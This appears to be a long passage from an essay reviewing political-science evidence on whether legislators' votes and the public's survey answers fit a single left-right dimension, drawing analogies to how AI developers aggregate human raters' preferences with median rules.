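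The strength of this effect should depend on the prompts. In the simulations, every proposal could differ from the status quo on every issue, so almost every vote involved the issues that separated the parties. Comparisons between candidate responses about gun control might resemble those votes. Responses to a request for a lentil soup recipe probably don't differ on anything the camps disagree about, so the raters' other differences, over length or tone, would show up clearly. A dataset with a few political prompts among thousands of everyday ones should show much less of the effect than one built around controversy.

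A developer who found a line of this kind and adopted its median would run into two problems. A rater's place on the line would reveal little about their preferences on issues that don't divide the camps, so the median would leave those issues unsettled. The median would also depend heavily on who was recruited. With 51 raters in one camp and 50 in the other, the median is the position of the most moderate person in the larger camp. Replacing one rater from that camp with one from the other would move the median across the gap. Raters couldn't gain by lying, but whoever chose them could decide which side of the gap the AI ended up on.

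A developer can also use the check that worked in the simulations. They can scale each camp's raters separately and see whether one dimension still suffices. This requires information about the raters besides their ratings, such as their party or their answers to a political questionnaire, and it works only if enough raters in each camp have judged the same responses.

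## Comparisons of legislatures: what happens when parties or agendas weaken

If party leaders and organizations produce the single dimension, a line should fit votes badly in legislatures that lack them, but it should still fit well if members' own ideology produces the dimension. A few legislatures come close to testing this because they had no parties, or lost them, while keeping most of their other rules. A line fits the votes less well in nearly all of them. It is harder to tell whether members' opinions were also less orderly, and the main study that compared opinions as well as votes found little difference in how orderly the opinions were.

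### A congress without parties

The Congress of the Confederate States, which sat during the American Civil War, is the nearest thing to a US Congress without parties. Jenkins and Napolio, in *Political Parties, Congressional Politics, and the American Civil War*, describe its structure and procedures as nearly identical to those of the Congress in Washington, which had two strong parties. Most roll calls in both congresses concerned the same five subjects: conscription, habeas corpus, slavery, the army's seizure of private goods, and how to pay for the war.

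*Partisan Preferences in Southern State Legislatures* (Gunning 2011) reports results from a 1999 article by Jeffery Jenkins, who scaled votes in the US and Confederate Houses. One dimension correctly classified 83 and 86 percent of votes in the two wartime US Houses, but only 68 and 73 percent in the two Confederate Houses. Guessing that every member voted with the majority would have been nearly as accurate as the one-dimensional model in the Confederate House, so the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) there was close to zero, compared with about 0.5 in the US House. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the gap, since *Roll Call Voting Records for the Confederate Congresses, 1862-1865* (Alexander and Beringer 1992) contains about 1,900 roll calls from the two Confederate chambers.

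A fit this poor could mean that members had firm views on many unrelated questions, or that they had few firm views at all. Jenkins (2000), in *Examining the robustness of ideological voting*, looked at how consistent individual members were. Members of the US Congress usually keep much the same position throughout their careers. But those who moved from the US House to the Confederate House did not, and their positions in Washington were a poor guide to their positions in Richmond. Within the Confederate House, though, members' positions were moderately stable from one session to the next, and became more so. This held even when Federal troops invaded, which ought to have weakened the tie between members and their voters.

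Jenkins concluded that very stable positions depend on a strong party system, but that ideologies will develop without one as long as ideological labels help people win elections. People who rate chatbot answers have neither parties nor elections. A contractor paid by the hour to compare answers gains nothing from a reputation as a dependable conservative, so any consistency in their ratings would have to come from their own beliefs.

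The comparison has a serious weakness, because the Confederacy's lack of parties was deliberate. According to Jenkins and Napolio, Southern Democrats used their majority in the convention that wrote the Confederate constitution to prohibit protective tariffs and federal spending on internal improvements, the two main issues on which their old opponents, the Whigs, had based their party. The Confederacy therefore removed the parties and the issues that had divided them at the same time, so we can't tell which change made voting less structured.

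The Confederate House also drew its members from one side of a civil war. Its single dimension may have been weak because the people who would have been at the other end of it were serving in Washington. Gunning notes that Poole and Rosenthal later counted four or five meaningful dimensions in the US House of 1815–25, but the Federalists' collapse had left that House one-sided too.

### Kansas and Nebraska

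Nebraska has had a nonpartisan, single-chamber legislature since 1937. According to the political science site Good Authority, ballots carry no party labels, the legislature has no party caucuses or majority and minority leaders, and members elect their speaker by secret ballot. Most legislators still think of themselves as Republicans or Democrats. Welch and Carlson (1973) therefore used Nebraska as a control case, in which members identify with parties but have no party leaders to follow.

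Gunning reports that Welch and Carlson sorted each session's roll calls into Guttman scales, groups of votes that a single ordering of the members reproduces almost without error. They typically needed about nine scales per session. Almost half of the roll calls fitted into some scale in the sessions of 1927, 1937 and 1947, but only 35 percent did in 1959 and 27 percent in 1969. Gunning attributes the decline to nonpartisan elections, but the timing fits poorly. The legislature had already been nonpartisan for ten years in 1947, so if the rules caused the decline, they took at least ten years to do so.

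Wright and Schaffner (2002), in *The Influence of Party*, compared Nebraska's legislature with the Senate of neighboring Kansas, which is partisan but otherwise similar. They examined both roll calls and the positions candidates took in their campaigns. They expected Nebraska candidates' positions to be less orderly because the parties there were not actively combining separate issues into two opposing packages.

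The candidates did not fit this expectation very well. Wikisum's *Wright and Schaffner*, a summary from an archive of graduate students' notes, describes a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying positions behind many answers. Candidates' positions lined up only somewhat more neatly in Kansas. In both states, a single dimension closely tied to party accounted for much of the pattern, and the gap between the two parties' candidates was about the same.

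The roll calls, however, were very different. In Kansas the main division was between Republicans and Democrats. In Nebraska the main division had some other source, and party mattered only on a second dimension. Wright and Schaffner conclude that where parties are not active in the legislature, "the clear structure found in partisan politics disappears".

These results support the institutional explanation of votes. Candidates in both states had similar packages of opinions, but votes followed those packages only in Kansas, where the chamber had party leaders. If roll calls only reflected ideology, Nebraska's should have looked like Kansas's.

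But a rater's task is more like stating a position than casting a roll-call vote. A candidate who gives an opinion on abortion has no bill to bargain over and no leader to satisfy, though voters may be watching. Under those conditions, the opinions of Nebraska's candidates fit a single dimension well. Critics of the legislative analogy can therefore cite Nebraska only as proof that roll calls are a poor guide to how people disagree, not as proof that people without party leaders disagree in many unrelated ways.

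Candidates follow politics more closely than typical citizens, and most have belonged to a party for years. Comparisons of politicians and the public on identical questions show how much these differences matter. Campaign positions also tend to concern issues on which the national parties have already taken sides, while a state legislature must also vote on subjects such as water rights and the licensing of barbers. Some of the gap between Nebraska's orderly candidates and its disorderly votes could come from this difference in subject rather than from leaders.

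The anonymous Wikisum notes raise two further objections. First, candidates' positions were equally structured and equally polarized in both states' elections, so the study can't support its claim that parties create the single dimension by trying to win office. Second, the two legislatures may call recorded votes for different reasons. Legislators in a partisan state often force recorded votes to embarrass their opponents, while Nebraska's might prefer votes that display cooperation. The two voting records would then contain different kinds of questions, even if the legislators disagreed in the same way.

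### How Nebraska polarized without changing its rules

Nebraska's legislature changed after Wright and Schaffner studied it. Good Authority, drawing on measurements by Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty, reports that over about a decade it polarized faster than any other in the country. By 2010 it was more polarized than Kansas's. It remained formally nonpartisan throughout, so its own rules can't explain the change.

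*Polarization without Parties* (Masket and Shor, 2014) uses interviews and campaign finance records to trace the polarization of Nebraska's legislature to term limits, which the state adopted in 2000 and which first forced members out in 2006. Many long-serving incumbents had to leave, and it was hard to find people to run for their seats, so the state parties recruited candidates. Republican officials looked for firm conservatives, and Democratic officials looked for reliable liberals. Donors also became less likely to give to a Republican in one district and a Democrat in another, which had been common.

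Much of the pressure to become partisan came from people outside the chamber, including party chairs, consultants, donors and the governor, while many legislators would have been content to remain nonpartisan. One former state Republican chairman recalled that "we were trying to partisanize the legislature". *Legislative Term Limits and Polarization* (Olson and Rogowski 2019) used roll calls from 1993 to 2016 and found the same effect of term limits on polarization in state legislatures more widely, which makes it less likely that Nebraska merely followed a national trend.

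The outsiders mainly influenced who served in the chamber. Party leaders inside a chamber have to persuade members to vote against their own views. Recruiters can instead find candidates who already hold the desired combination of views, and donors can help keep them in office. Members chosen this way will sincerely vote along a single dimension without being told to. This makes it hard to say whether parties or ideology produce that dimension, because here the members' ideology is real but the parties selected the members.

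Raters do not usually pass through a filter of this kind. A company that hires people to compare answers may test their spelling or attention, but it has no reason to turn away those who combine liberal and conservative opinions, so its ratings would include people who would be missing from a Nebraska ballot. But the filter could return if organized groups sent their members to a project that let anyone volunteer.

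The Nebraska evidence is about polarization, the distance between the two parties' typical members, rather than dimensionality itself. Polarization and one-dimensional voting usually go together, because a single line tends to fit votes well when two camps are far apart. This happens in simulated legislatures even when members disagree about many issues.

### When one party dominates

The American South allows a larger test of selection, because for much of the twentieth century almost every Southern legislator was a Democrat. Gunning compared ten lower houses in 1961–62, when nearly all registered voters took part in the same Democratic primary, with the same houses in 1999–2000, when each party chose its own candidates. In seven of the ten, more than 40 percent of legislators in the earlier period were in the middle third of the scaled range. By 1999–2000 the share in the middle third had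 fallen in every state except Mississippi, and it fell most in the five states where Republicans had become most competitive. Voting had been multidimensional in the one-party period but was mainly one-dimensional in the two-party period.

Gunning points out that scaling stretches or shrinks each session's positions to fit the same range, so the middle third in 1961 need not cover the same opinions as the middle third in 1999. The civil rights movement also came between the two periods and changed who could vote and what legislators argued about.

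Legislatures with a single party were not always disorderly either. Gunning cites a study of the Florida Senate between 1947 and 1961 in which slightly more than half of 305 roll calls had a regional structure. Senators from the rural north worked together to stop the growing south from getting its share of seats and money. A common interest was enough to hold a coalition together without two parties, though it divided senators by region rather than by party.

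*Party Competition and Legislative Conflict* uses a stronger design to study the South from 1880 to 1930, when party competition there was disappearing. It follows eight chambers in five states over 183 sessions, comparing each chamber with itself over time after removing changes common to all of them in a given year. As the Democrats' share of seats rose, a line fitted the votes less well. The estimates imply that an all-Democratic chamber would have an APRE about 0.3 lower than one with a bare Democratic majority.

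The change could be abrupt, as it was in Virginia's House of Delegates. In 1888 the House had a substantial Republican minority, and one dimension achieved an APRE of 0.58. By 1890 the minority had shrunk by nearly two thirds, and the APRE had fallen to 0.28. The remaining Republicans still seemed to vote together, but the Democrats did not.

Part of this drop could be arithmetic. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, half of the votes are pure party fights. On each of the other votes, 40 members dissent, and the party line accounts for only 8 of them. If the parties have 55 and 45 members, one vote of each kind produces 85 minority votes in total. The party line accounts for 53 of them, giving an APRE of 0.62. If the parties have 90 and 10 members, it accounts for 18 out of 50, and the APRE is 0.36. The APRE is lower in the second case because fewer members are on the losing side of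 each party fight, even though members are no less loyal to their parties.

The range of opinion in these chambers was also narrowing, as white Democrats shut Black voters and other opponents out of politics. Olson adjusts for poll taxes, literacy requirements and the makeup of the population, which changes the estimate only from −0.69 to −0.58. But these adjustments can't fully separate the loss of a party from the loss of the people who had voted for it. Ratings of AI responses can have a similar problem. If a developer recruits almost all its raters from one political camp, the division between the camps may barely appear in the data, however important it is among the system's users.

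Local governments provide many legislatures to compare. In *Party Competition and Coalitional Stability*, Bucchianeri (2020) collected roll calls from 151 city and county councils that publish their records through the same online service. Only 24 of them hold partisan elections. Bucchianeri scaled each council separately and used the gap between the parties in the 2008 presidential vote to measure how evenly its electorate was divided.

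A one-dimensional model fit noticeably better only in councils with partisan elections and a closely divided electorate. *Party Competition and Coalitional Stability* reports that coalitions elsewhere shifted over time and from issue to issue. The table lists the four most balanced and the four most lopsided partisan councils.

| Partisan council | Obama's share of the vote in 2008 | APRE of one dimension |
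|---|---|---|
| Gulfport, Mississippi | 50% | 0.76 |
| Jackson County, Missouri | 49% | 0.94 |
| Hattiesburg, Mississippi | 56% | 0.94 |
| Louisville, Kentucky | 56% | 0.65 |
| Ann Arbor, Michigan | 83% | 0.73 |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 84% | 0.69 |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | 90% | 0.58 |
| Washington, DC | 93% | 0.61 |

Among all 24, the median APRE is 0.90 in the more balanced half and 0.69 in the other. In Bucchianeri's regressions, which also control for council size and the number of votes, the advantage of partisan elections seems to disappear once one party wins roughly 70 to 75 percent of the local vote.

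These scores are much higher than those for Congress, but they don't mean that councils are more ideological, because a council of five or seven people has few possible orderings and a line fits it easily. The result also weakens when Bucchianeri measures balance by residents' ideology, which is possible for 122 of the councils. It nearly vanishes if councils are then compared only with others in the same state. Cities also choose whether to hold partisan elections, and those that do may have chosen them because their politics were already organized that way.

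Among the nonpartisan councils, which are more relevant to AI, the fit of a single dimension was almost the same whether the electorate was evenly divided or one-sided. Two political camps are enough to produce a single dimension in simulations, but the camps in an evenly divided town may not differ much about zoning and contracts, which take up much of a council's time. The council's members may also come mostly from one camp. If raters' political camps have as little to do with most prompts as national politics has with zoning, we should expect a single dimension to fit their judgments equally poorly.

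### Obeying or agreeing

In all these comparisons, several things differ at once, including who runs for office and what the legislature discusses. Other researchers try to isolate the pressure that leaders put on votes. This is difficult because a member who votes with the party may be obeying its leaders or simply agreeing with them. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that the usual measures of party unity can't distinguish between the two, as Jenkins, Crespin and Carson (2003) explain in *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress*.

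James Snyder and Tim Groseclose proposed a way around this in 2000. They assumed that leaders don't pressure members when a vote is sure to be lopsided, so they estimated members' positions only from votes in which the winning side had more than 65 percent. Then they tested whether a member's party still helped to predict the other, closer votes. It did on many of them. In the House of 1977–78, for example, they found significant party effects on 56 percent of close votes.

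McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) disagreed in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*. If party leaders get members to vote against their own positions, a Democrat and a Republican at the same point on the line should sometimes vote differently. A model with a separate cutting point for each party should then fit better than a model with one cutting point for everyone. For the House from 1947 to 1998, the improvement was marginal at best. This suggests that party pressure on particular votes explains little beyond what members' positions already predict.

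However, McCarty and colleagues also looked at legislators who switched parties, and found that party discipline affected where their ideal points lay. A member's estimated position therefore partly reflects party membership and isn't a pure measure of personal belief. Switchers are an imperfect test, since someone may change parties because their opinions have changed or because they need to please different voters.

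Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, explain why constant party pressure is hard to detect. Suppose party leaders push every Democrat to the left by the same amount on every vote. Scaling will place them all farther left than their own views would, and any test that takes those positions as given will find no pressure. Such tests can detect only pressure that varies from vote to vote.

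They looked for this variation by comparing the actual gap between the parties' votes on each roll call with the gap predicted from members' positions. They found the variation in every House but one between 1877 and 1999. The difference between the actual and predicted gaps was larger on votes where leaders are thought to care most about loyalty, such as those on procedure and on organizing the chamber.

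Cox and Poole also think that Snyder and Groseclose's method finds too many party effects. They simulated 500 votes in a legislature with no party pressure, and the method still produced significant party effects on 209 of them, or 42 percent. This happens because the method fits a straight line to the probability that a legislator votes with the right, which rises along a curve from the left of the chamber to the right. The resulting errors differ systematically between the two sides of the chamber, and so between the parties. With their own test, Cox and Poole found party effects on 28 percent of the close votes in 1977–78, half the original figure.

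Evidence from retirements depends less on the shape of a curve. Jenkins and colleagues reasoned that House members who are about to retire no longer need anything from their party. They compared members' positions in the last six months of consecutive Congresses from 1975 to 1998, using 3,844 observations. Retiring members no longer need their voters either, so the comparison group was members who were leaving the House to run for higher office and still wanted the party's help.

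The results suggested that parties influenced procedural votes, and votes on the final passage of bills much less. Almost all of this influence came from the majority party. Unlike retirees, candidates for higher office need the support of voters, often in a whole state, as well as that of their party. But few voters follow procedural votes, so the need to please them is unlikely to explain this result.

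Insincere votes can also make Congress look less one-dimensional than its members are. Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don't Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* (2026) describes Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis's study of "protest voting", or voting against bills one actually prefers, in the House from 1889 to 2022. When a member on the far left joins the right against a moderate bill, the vote doesn't fit a single left-right line, although a sincere vote would have.

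The more careful estimates suggest that party leaders directly change a modest number of votes. This weakens the version of the institutional argument in which leaders force many independent-minded members into line. It is weaker evidence against the version in which parties influence who gets elected and how members vote throughout their careers, because scaling counts both influences as part of the member's own position. Direct pressure is also concentrated on procedural votes, which often determine what the House votes on next.

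### Agenda control in the House since 1875

*Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, by Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna, tests whether party leaders' control of the agenda makes the House look more one-dimensional, using both whole Congresses and individual roll calls. The comparison of whole Congresses is hard to interpret alone. Members of a united party are more willing to give their leaders power, so strong agenda control and well-sorted members tend to appear together, and either could explain a good one-dimensional fit. Roll calls within one Congress involve the same members, so a difference between tightly controlled votes and other votes is better evidence of the effect of agenda control.

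Cox and Poole's results suggest that a legislature's rules affect party influence. They found important changes in that influence around 1961, when the leadership packed the Rules Committee with additional members, and after the procedural reforms of 1973.

Roll calls omit the questions that leaders kept off the floor, but the extra dimensions in cosponsored bills give some idea of them. Together, roll calls and cosponsorships make it likely that agendas hide some disagreement in Congress, but they don't establish how much.

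### One bill at a time

The way researchers pool votes can also make a legislature look simpler. They usually scale all the votes of a two-year Congress together. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) instead scaled votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill and by policy area. They used optimal classification, a method for finding the positions that misclassify the fewest votes, and measured how many errors each added dimension removed.

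Roberts and colleagues found that describing the votes on most major bills, taken one bill at a time, required more than one dimension. As they pooled more votes, the record seemed to have fewer dimensions, and the liberal–conservative one became more dominant. The legislators and their leaders were the same in both analyses, so party discipline can't explain the difference.

Suppose, for example, that a Congress holds two votes on each of ten bills. One vote follows party lines, and the other depends on an issue specific to that bill, such as whether a member's district grows sugar or has a naval base. Within a single bill, the specific issue explains half of the votes, so any description of the voting would include it. When all ten bills are pooled, party explains 10 of the 20 votes and each specific issue explains only one. Adding a dimension for sugar then improves the fit so little that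 an analyst would probably dismiss it as noise, and would do the same for the other nine issues.

When a bill has only a few roll calls, an extra dimension may only fit chance patterns in the votes, so some bills probably look more complex than they are. This is less of a problem for whole policy areas, which contain more votes. Roberts and colleagues found that several dimensions were the norm there too.

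A preference dataset also pools many small, separate judgments, so an analyst who scales thousands of them together could find a single strong dimension for the same reason. Suppose the raters differ mainly over how cautious an AI should be in general, but on prompts about medicine doses they divide by whether they have nursed a sick relative. The general caution dimension would describe the whole dataset well, but its median would be a poor guide to what the AI should do when someone asks about a dose.

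If each topic had a single line of its own, a developer could take a separate median on each, and each median would be stable for its topic. But Roberts and colleagues found several dimensions within single bills. If ratings resemble bills in this respect, raters could disagree about the medicine question in two ways at once, such as how much to warn and whether to ask who the medicine is for. The possible answers could then form a cycle within that one topic, even though the dataset as a whole looked like a line.

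## Surveys of the public: opinion without whips or agendas

Surveys are the closest political counterpart to rating AI responses. Respondents answer separate questions in private, without having to obey a party leader or hold a coalition together. If whips and agendas were the only source of the single dimension in Congress, it should disappear in survey answers. In the best recent American test, one dimension still predicts the public's answers better than several do, but it predicts them poorly. For a developer who hopes to use a median rule, the poor prediction is a bigger problem than the number of dimensions.

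### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared people who ran for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on issues such as jobs, aid to education, federal housing and foreign aid. Converse measured constraint, which is how closely a person's answers to different questions are linked. In the table, 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

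| Average connection between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

In Converse's data, candidates' views on housing predicted their views on foreign aid slightly better than voters' views on housing predicted their views on education. Party preference was almost unrelated to voters' views.

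Some of the public's opinions were also connected differently from politicians' opinions. A legislator who campaigned for tax cuts would usually oppose new welfare programs, but among the public, people who favored more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on cutting taxes. People can easily hold both opinions if they don't have to draw up a budget.

The candidates in this study answered a questionnaire, so no whip made their answers consistent. The same was true of the candidates in Kansas and Nebraska, whose stated positions fitted a single dimension even where the votes did not. But candidates need a party's nomination and the support of voters who may remember what they said.

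Converse's figures are almost seventy years old and come from a period when the American parties overlapped considerably. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, argues that the share of the electorate whose opinions are constrained by ideology has risen dramatically since then. Low correlations also do not show whether people divide along several independent lines or along one line that they mostly ignore.

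### Hiding a tenth of the answers

Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. They use a spatial model much like the one behind NOMINATE, in which the probability that a person answers yes to a question is:

P(yes) = Φ(α + β · γ)

Here γ is the person's ideal point, α reflects how popular a yes is overall, and β measures how strongly the answer depends on the ideal point. The function Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a probability. In a two-dimensional model, γ and β each have one number per dimension, and the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products.

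With no dimensions, β · γ drops out, and the model predicts the more popular answer for everyone. Marble and Tyler measure dimensionality as the number of dimensions that gives the best predictions, and constraint as how much those predictions improve on this baseline.

A model with more dimensions always fits the answers used to estimate it at least as well as a model with fewer, because it can also fit chance patterns. Marble and Tyler therefore judge each model by its held-out accuracy, the share of hidden answers it predicts correctly. They hide a random 10 percent of individual answers rather than all of a person's answers or a whole question, because the model needs some answers from each person and to each question to make its estimates. Someone who answered 28 questions loses about three, leaving about 25 to estimate that person's ideal point. For their more precise estimates, they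 repeat this ten times, hiding each answer once.

They applied this to several groups:

- The US Senate of 2005–07, with 102 members and 645 roll calls.
- A survey in which 225 state legislators answered 31 policy questions anonymously. David Broockman, a political scientist, ran it alongside a survey of the public.
- A questionnaire on which 12,794 candidates for office publicly committed themselves to positions. It had 225 questions, but 79 percent of the possible answers were missing.
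- The 2012 American National Election Studies, in which 2,054 members of the public answered 28 questions.
- The 2012 Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, which asked 54,068 people how they would vote on ten proposals, nearly all of which had come before Congress.

They first fitted models with 0 to 25 dimensions to data from the Senate and the election study. For the public, held-out accuracy was highest with one dimension and fell as they added more. With enough dimensions, a model could do worse than the baseline that ignores ideal points. In the Senate, two or three dimensions looked very slightly better than one, but the difference was within the margin of error.

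| Group | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| US senators | about 70% | nearly 90% |
| State legislators, anonymous survey | just over 60% | 83% |
| Candidates, public questionnaire | over 65% | 75% |
| Public, election study | 62% | 69% |
| Public, proposals before Congress | 63% | 71% |

One dimension removes about two thirds of the baseline's errors in the Senate and about a fifth among the public. This measure is similar to aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE), except that it is calculated on answers the model has not seen.

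The candidates' questionnaire is the exception among the datasets on politicians. One dimension added less than 10 points there, and a second added about 2 more. Marble and Tyler suspect that poor data explains this, because question wording changed between states and years and researchers had to merge questions that were similar but not identical.

### Same questions, different people

The gap between politicians and the public might have causes other than how they think. Congress may vote on unusually divisive questions, or survey respondents may answer carelessly because nothing depends on their answers. Politicians are also older, richer and better educated than most people. Marble and Tyler checked each of these possible explanations.

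Comparing the public's answers on proposals before Congress with senators' real votes on the same measures holds the agenda constant. Even with only eight roll calls, one dimension raised accuracy in the Senate from under 60 percent to nearly 90, compared with a gain of 8 points for the public. Among members of the public who resembled senators demographically, accuracy rose from 63 to 79 percent. Demographics therefore explain perhaps a third of the difference, but senators' votes were still much easier to predict.

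To hold incentives constant, Marble and Tyler used Broockman's paired surveys of legislators and the public, which shared some identical questions. The legislators answered anonymously, so neither group stood to gain or lose anything by its answers. One dimension predicted the legislators' answers well but the public's poorly. Marble and Tyler conclude that this gap exists mainly because politicians organize their political views more systematically than most citizens do.

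The survey results directly challenge the simplest institutional account. Respondents have no party whips, yet the extra dimensions that critics would expect to find did not improve the predictions. Legislators can also answer consistently without pressure from a whip.

The challenge is weaker against other versions of the account. Marble and Tyler gave both groups the same agenda, but this did not remove the agenda's influence, because the measures they compared had all reached the Senate floor. The survey's tenth question, about the Bowles–Simpson budget plan, had no matching vote because Congress never voted on it. Political survey writers also tend to ask about whatever the parties are fighting over. A shared agenda can't explain why senators are more predictable than voters, but it could help explain why one dimension works best for both. Anonymity also doesn't change which candidates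 party recruiters and donors selected. In Nebraska, that selection produced orderly voting without formal parties in the chamber.

Short surveys are also poor at revealing minor dimensions. Marble and Tyler show in a simulation that their method finds the right number of dimensions in datasets of about this size. But suppose a second dimension affects only three of 28 questions. When one of the three is hidden, the model has only two answers from which to estimate each person's position on that dimension, and a wrong estimate makes its predictions less accurate. The test could therefore easily miss a real division among respondents. It shows that a second dimension doesn't help predict answers to these questions, which is a slightly weaker claim than that people disagree along only one.

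### Stable opinions that fit no line

If a line explains so little, the obvious explanation for most of the public's answers is noise, since people misread questions, lose interest and click at random. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, tested this by asking the same people the same questions in January and again in February 2014. Each question offered seven concrete policies, ordered from left to right. The two at the left end were further left than almost any Democrat in Congress would support, and the two at the other end were equally far right.

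The average correlation was 0.56 between a person's answers on the same issue at different times, but only 0.13 between answers on different issues. If everyone had an ideological position and merely made mistakes in reporting it, these correlations should be about equal, and a person's January answer on guns would predict their February answer on guns no better than their February answer on taxes. Dividing 0.13 by 0.56 gives a rough correction for noise, which raises the correlation between issues to only about 0.23. Many people seem to hold real opinions about guns and taxes that have little to do with each other.

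Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, put numbers on this using the same surveys. They treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = (position on the line × the issue's link to the line) + stable personal view + change between surveys

Only the answers of the 513 people who were surveyed twice can separate stable personal views from instability. Averaged over the issues, the line accounted for 14 percent of the variation in answers, stable personal views for 42 percent and instability for 45 percent (rounded figures). The line therefore explains about a quarter of the stable variation, which agrees well with the corrected correlation from Broockman's data. Among state legislators asked about the same issues, Lauderdale and colleagues attribute 55 percent of the variation to the line.

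The averages hide large differences between issues. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care were the most closely tied to the single dimension. Opinions on marijuana and immigration were among the most stable, but they could hardly be predicted from a person's other opinions. Opinions on unions fit the dimension poorly, and people did not very reliably give the same answer when asked twice.

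Lauderdale and colleagues, who disagree with Marble and Tyler about a second dimension, found that adding one raised the share of variation due to ideology from 14 to 24 percent. Treier and Hillygus, in *The Nature of Political Ideology in the Contemporary Electorate*, also conclude that Americans' policy preferences are multidimensional, with separate economic and social dimensions. They warn that a one-dimensional model will mispredict the votes of people who are, for example, liberal on taxes and conservative on abortion.

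Much of this disagreement comes from what each group measures. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, and one dimension accounts for 14 percent of the variation. Someone who knew everyone's exact position on that dimension would predict ½ + arcsin(√0.14)/π of the answers correctly, or 62 percent. With two dimensions and 24 percent of the variation, the figure would be 66 percent. A second dimension that nearly doubles the explained variation thus adds at most about four points of accuracy. When researchers must estimate both positions from one or two dozen unreliable answers, estimation error can erase that gain.

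Marble and Tyler's results are thus compatible with a second dimension that exists but is hard to use. Leaving it out is sensible when forecasting answers but would be rash when choosing a collective rule, because even a minor second dimension can make the median unstable.

Instability matters to a developer too. If a rater prefers the shorter of two responses on Monday and the longer on Thursday, no rule can satisfy both judgments, and this is hardly a disagreement about values. Only asking raters the same question more than once can show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from such instability. Lauderdale and colleagues expect even more instability and less ideology on issues less prominent than the ones they studied, and whether a chatbot should use bullet points is far less prominent.

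### Who follows the line

Some members of the public are much more constrained than others. Among people who called themselves more than slightly liberal or conservative, Marble and Tyler's one-dimensional model raised accuracy from 60 to 73 percent. They found more constraint among people who were older, richer, better educated or more engaged in politics. Conservatives and Republicans came closest to politicians.

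The result for conservatives and Republicans shrank when Marble and Tyler analyzed each group by itself. This suggests that the line mostly separates them from everyone else and describes less of how they differ from one another, as in the simulated legislatures with two distant camps.

Lauderdale and colleagues used a short quiz to split their respondents at the median of political knowledge. A single dimension accounted for 23 percent of the variation in answers among the more knowledgeable half and 12 percent among the less knowledgeable half. The less knowledgeable half also changed their answers more, with instability accounting for 51 percent of the variation, compared with 38 percent in the other half.

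The lines also differed. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions for people with less political knowledge, but among the worst for people with more. So even if both groups are called "one-dimensional", a position on one group's line doesn't translate neatly into a position on the other's. A company that recruited only well-educated political enthusiasts as raters would probably find a stronger line than exists among its users, and perhaps a different one.

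### Moderate scores and moderate opinions

A median rule on an ideological scale selects someone near the middle, but Broockman's respondents near the middle mostly did not favor moderate policies. On questions with seven policy options, people near the center of a standard left-right scale, built from separate yes-or-no questions, chose extreme policies about as often as people at the ends. They scored near the center because they combined some very liberal opinions with some very conservative ones.

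On a typical question, about 45 percent of the public chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position. The state legislators did so slightly less often. In both groups, 18 percent chose the moderate option. But when Broockman averaged each person's answers, the public looked moderate and the legislators looked extreme, because the legislators' answers nearly all leaned the same way.

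*Public Opinion and Political Representation* (Broockman 2015) gives an example with five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three issues, though not the same three, and on every issue three of the five voters take the liberal side. All five score 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A legislator who votes with the majority on every issue scores 1 and appears more liberal than every voter in the district. To match the voters' score, the legislator would have to vote against the majority on any two issues.

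The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the five issues are five habits of an assistant, such as whether it volunteers criticism or asks follow-up questions, and three of five raters want each habit. Every rater has the same position on the scale, so the median is not in dispute. A developer who builds an assistant with a score of 0.6 will still disappoint a majority on two of the five habits. A separate vote on each habit would avoid the problem.

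### When the middle option comes last

Low constraint also undermines the median within a single question, because people's actual preferences may not be single-peaked along a line even if it captures everything those preferences have in common.

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to a medical question: a refusal, an answer with warnings and a plain answer. Twenty of them go by how cautious they think an AI should be in general. The other 80 go by tastes unrelated to their judgments on other prompts. When opinion is evenly split between two of the answers, a model given the raters' positions on a line from least to most cautious will correctly predict all 20 of the first group and, by chance, half of the 80, for a total of 60. Guessing would get 50 right. Using the line therefore removes 10 of the 50 errors, or 20 percent, which is about what Marble and Tyler found for the public.

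A refusal, an answer with warnings and a plain answer can be ranked in six ways. If all six rankings are equally common among the 80 raters, about 27 raters put the answer with warnings last. Those 27 raters' preferences are not single-peaked on the line from refusal to plain answer, because they rank the middle option last. Placing a different answer in the middle wouldn't help, since about 27 raters would rank that one last too.

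Raters like these can gain by misreporting their favorite when a median rule picks the outcome. Suppose a rater likes a refusal best, a plain answer next and an answer with warnings least, while a second rater names the answer with warnings and a third names the plain answer. If the first rater honestly names the refusal, the median is the answer with warnings, that rater's least favorite. If the first rater names the plain answer instead, it becomes the median.

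When private tastes are evenly balanced they cancel out in a majority vote, so the 20 raters who follow the line decide the result. But tastes on a particular prompt may well be lopsided. Suppose they are distributed like this:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, private taste | Plain answer | Warnings | Refusal |
| 26, private taste | Warnings | Refusal | Plain answer |
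| 26, private taste | Refusal | Plain answer | Warnings |
| 10, on the line | Warnings | Plain answer | Refusal |
| 10, on the line | Warnings | Refusal | Plain answer |

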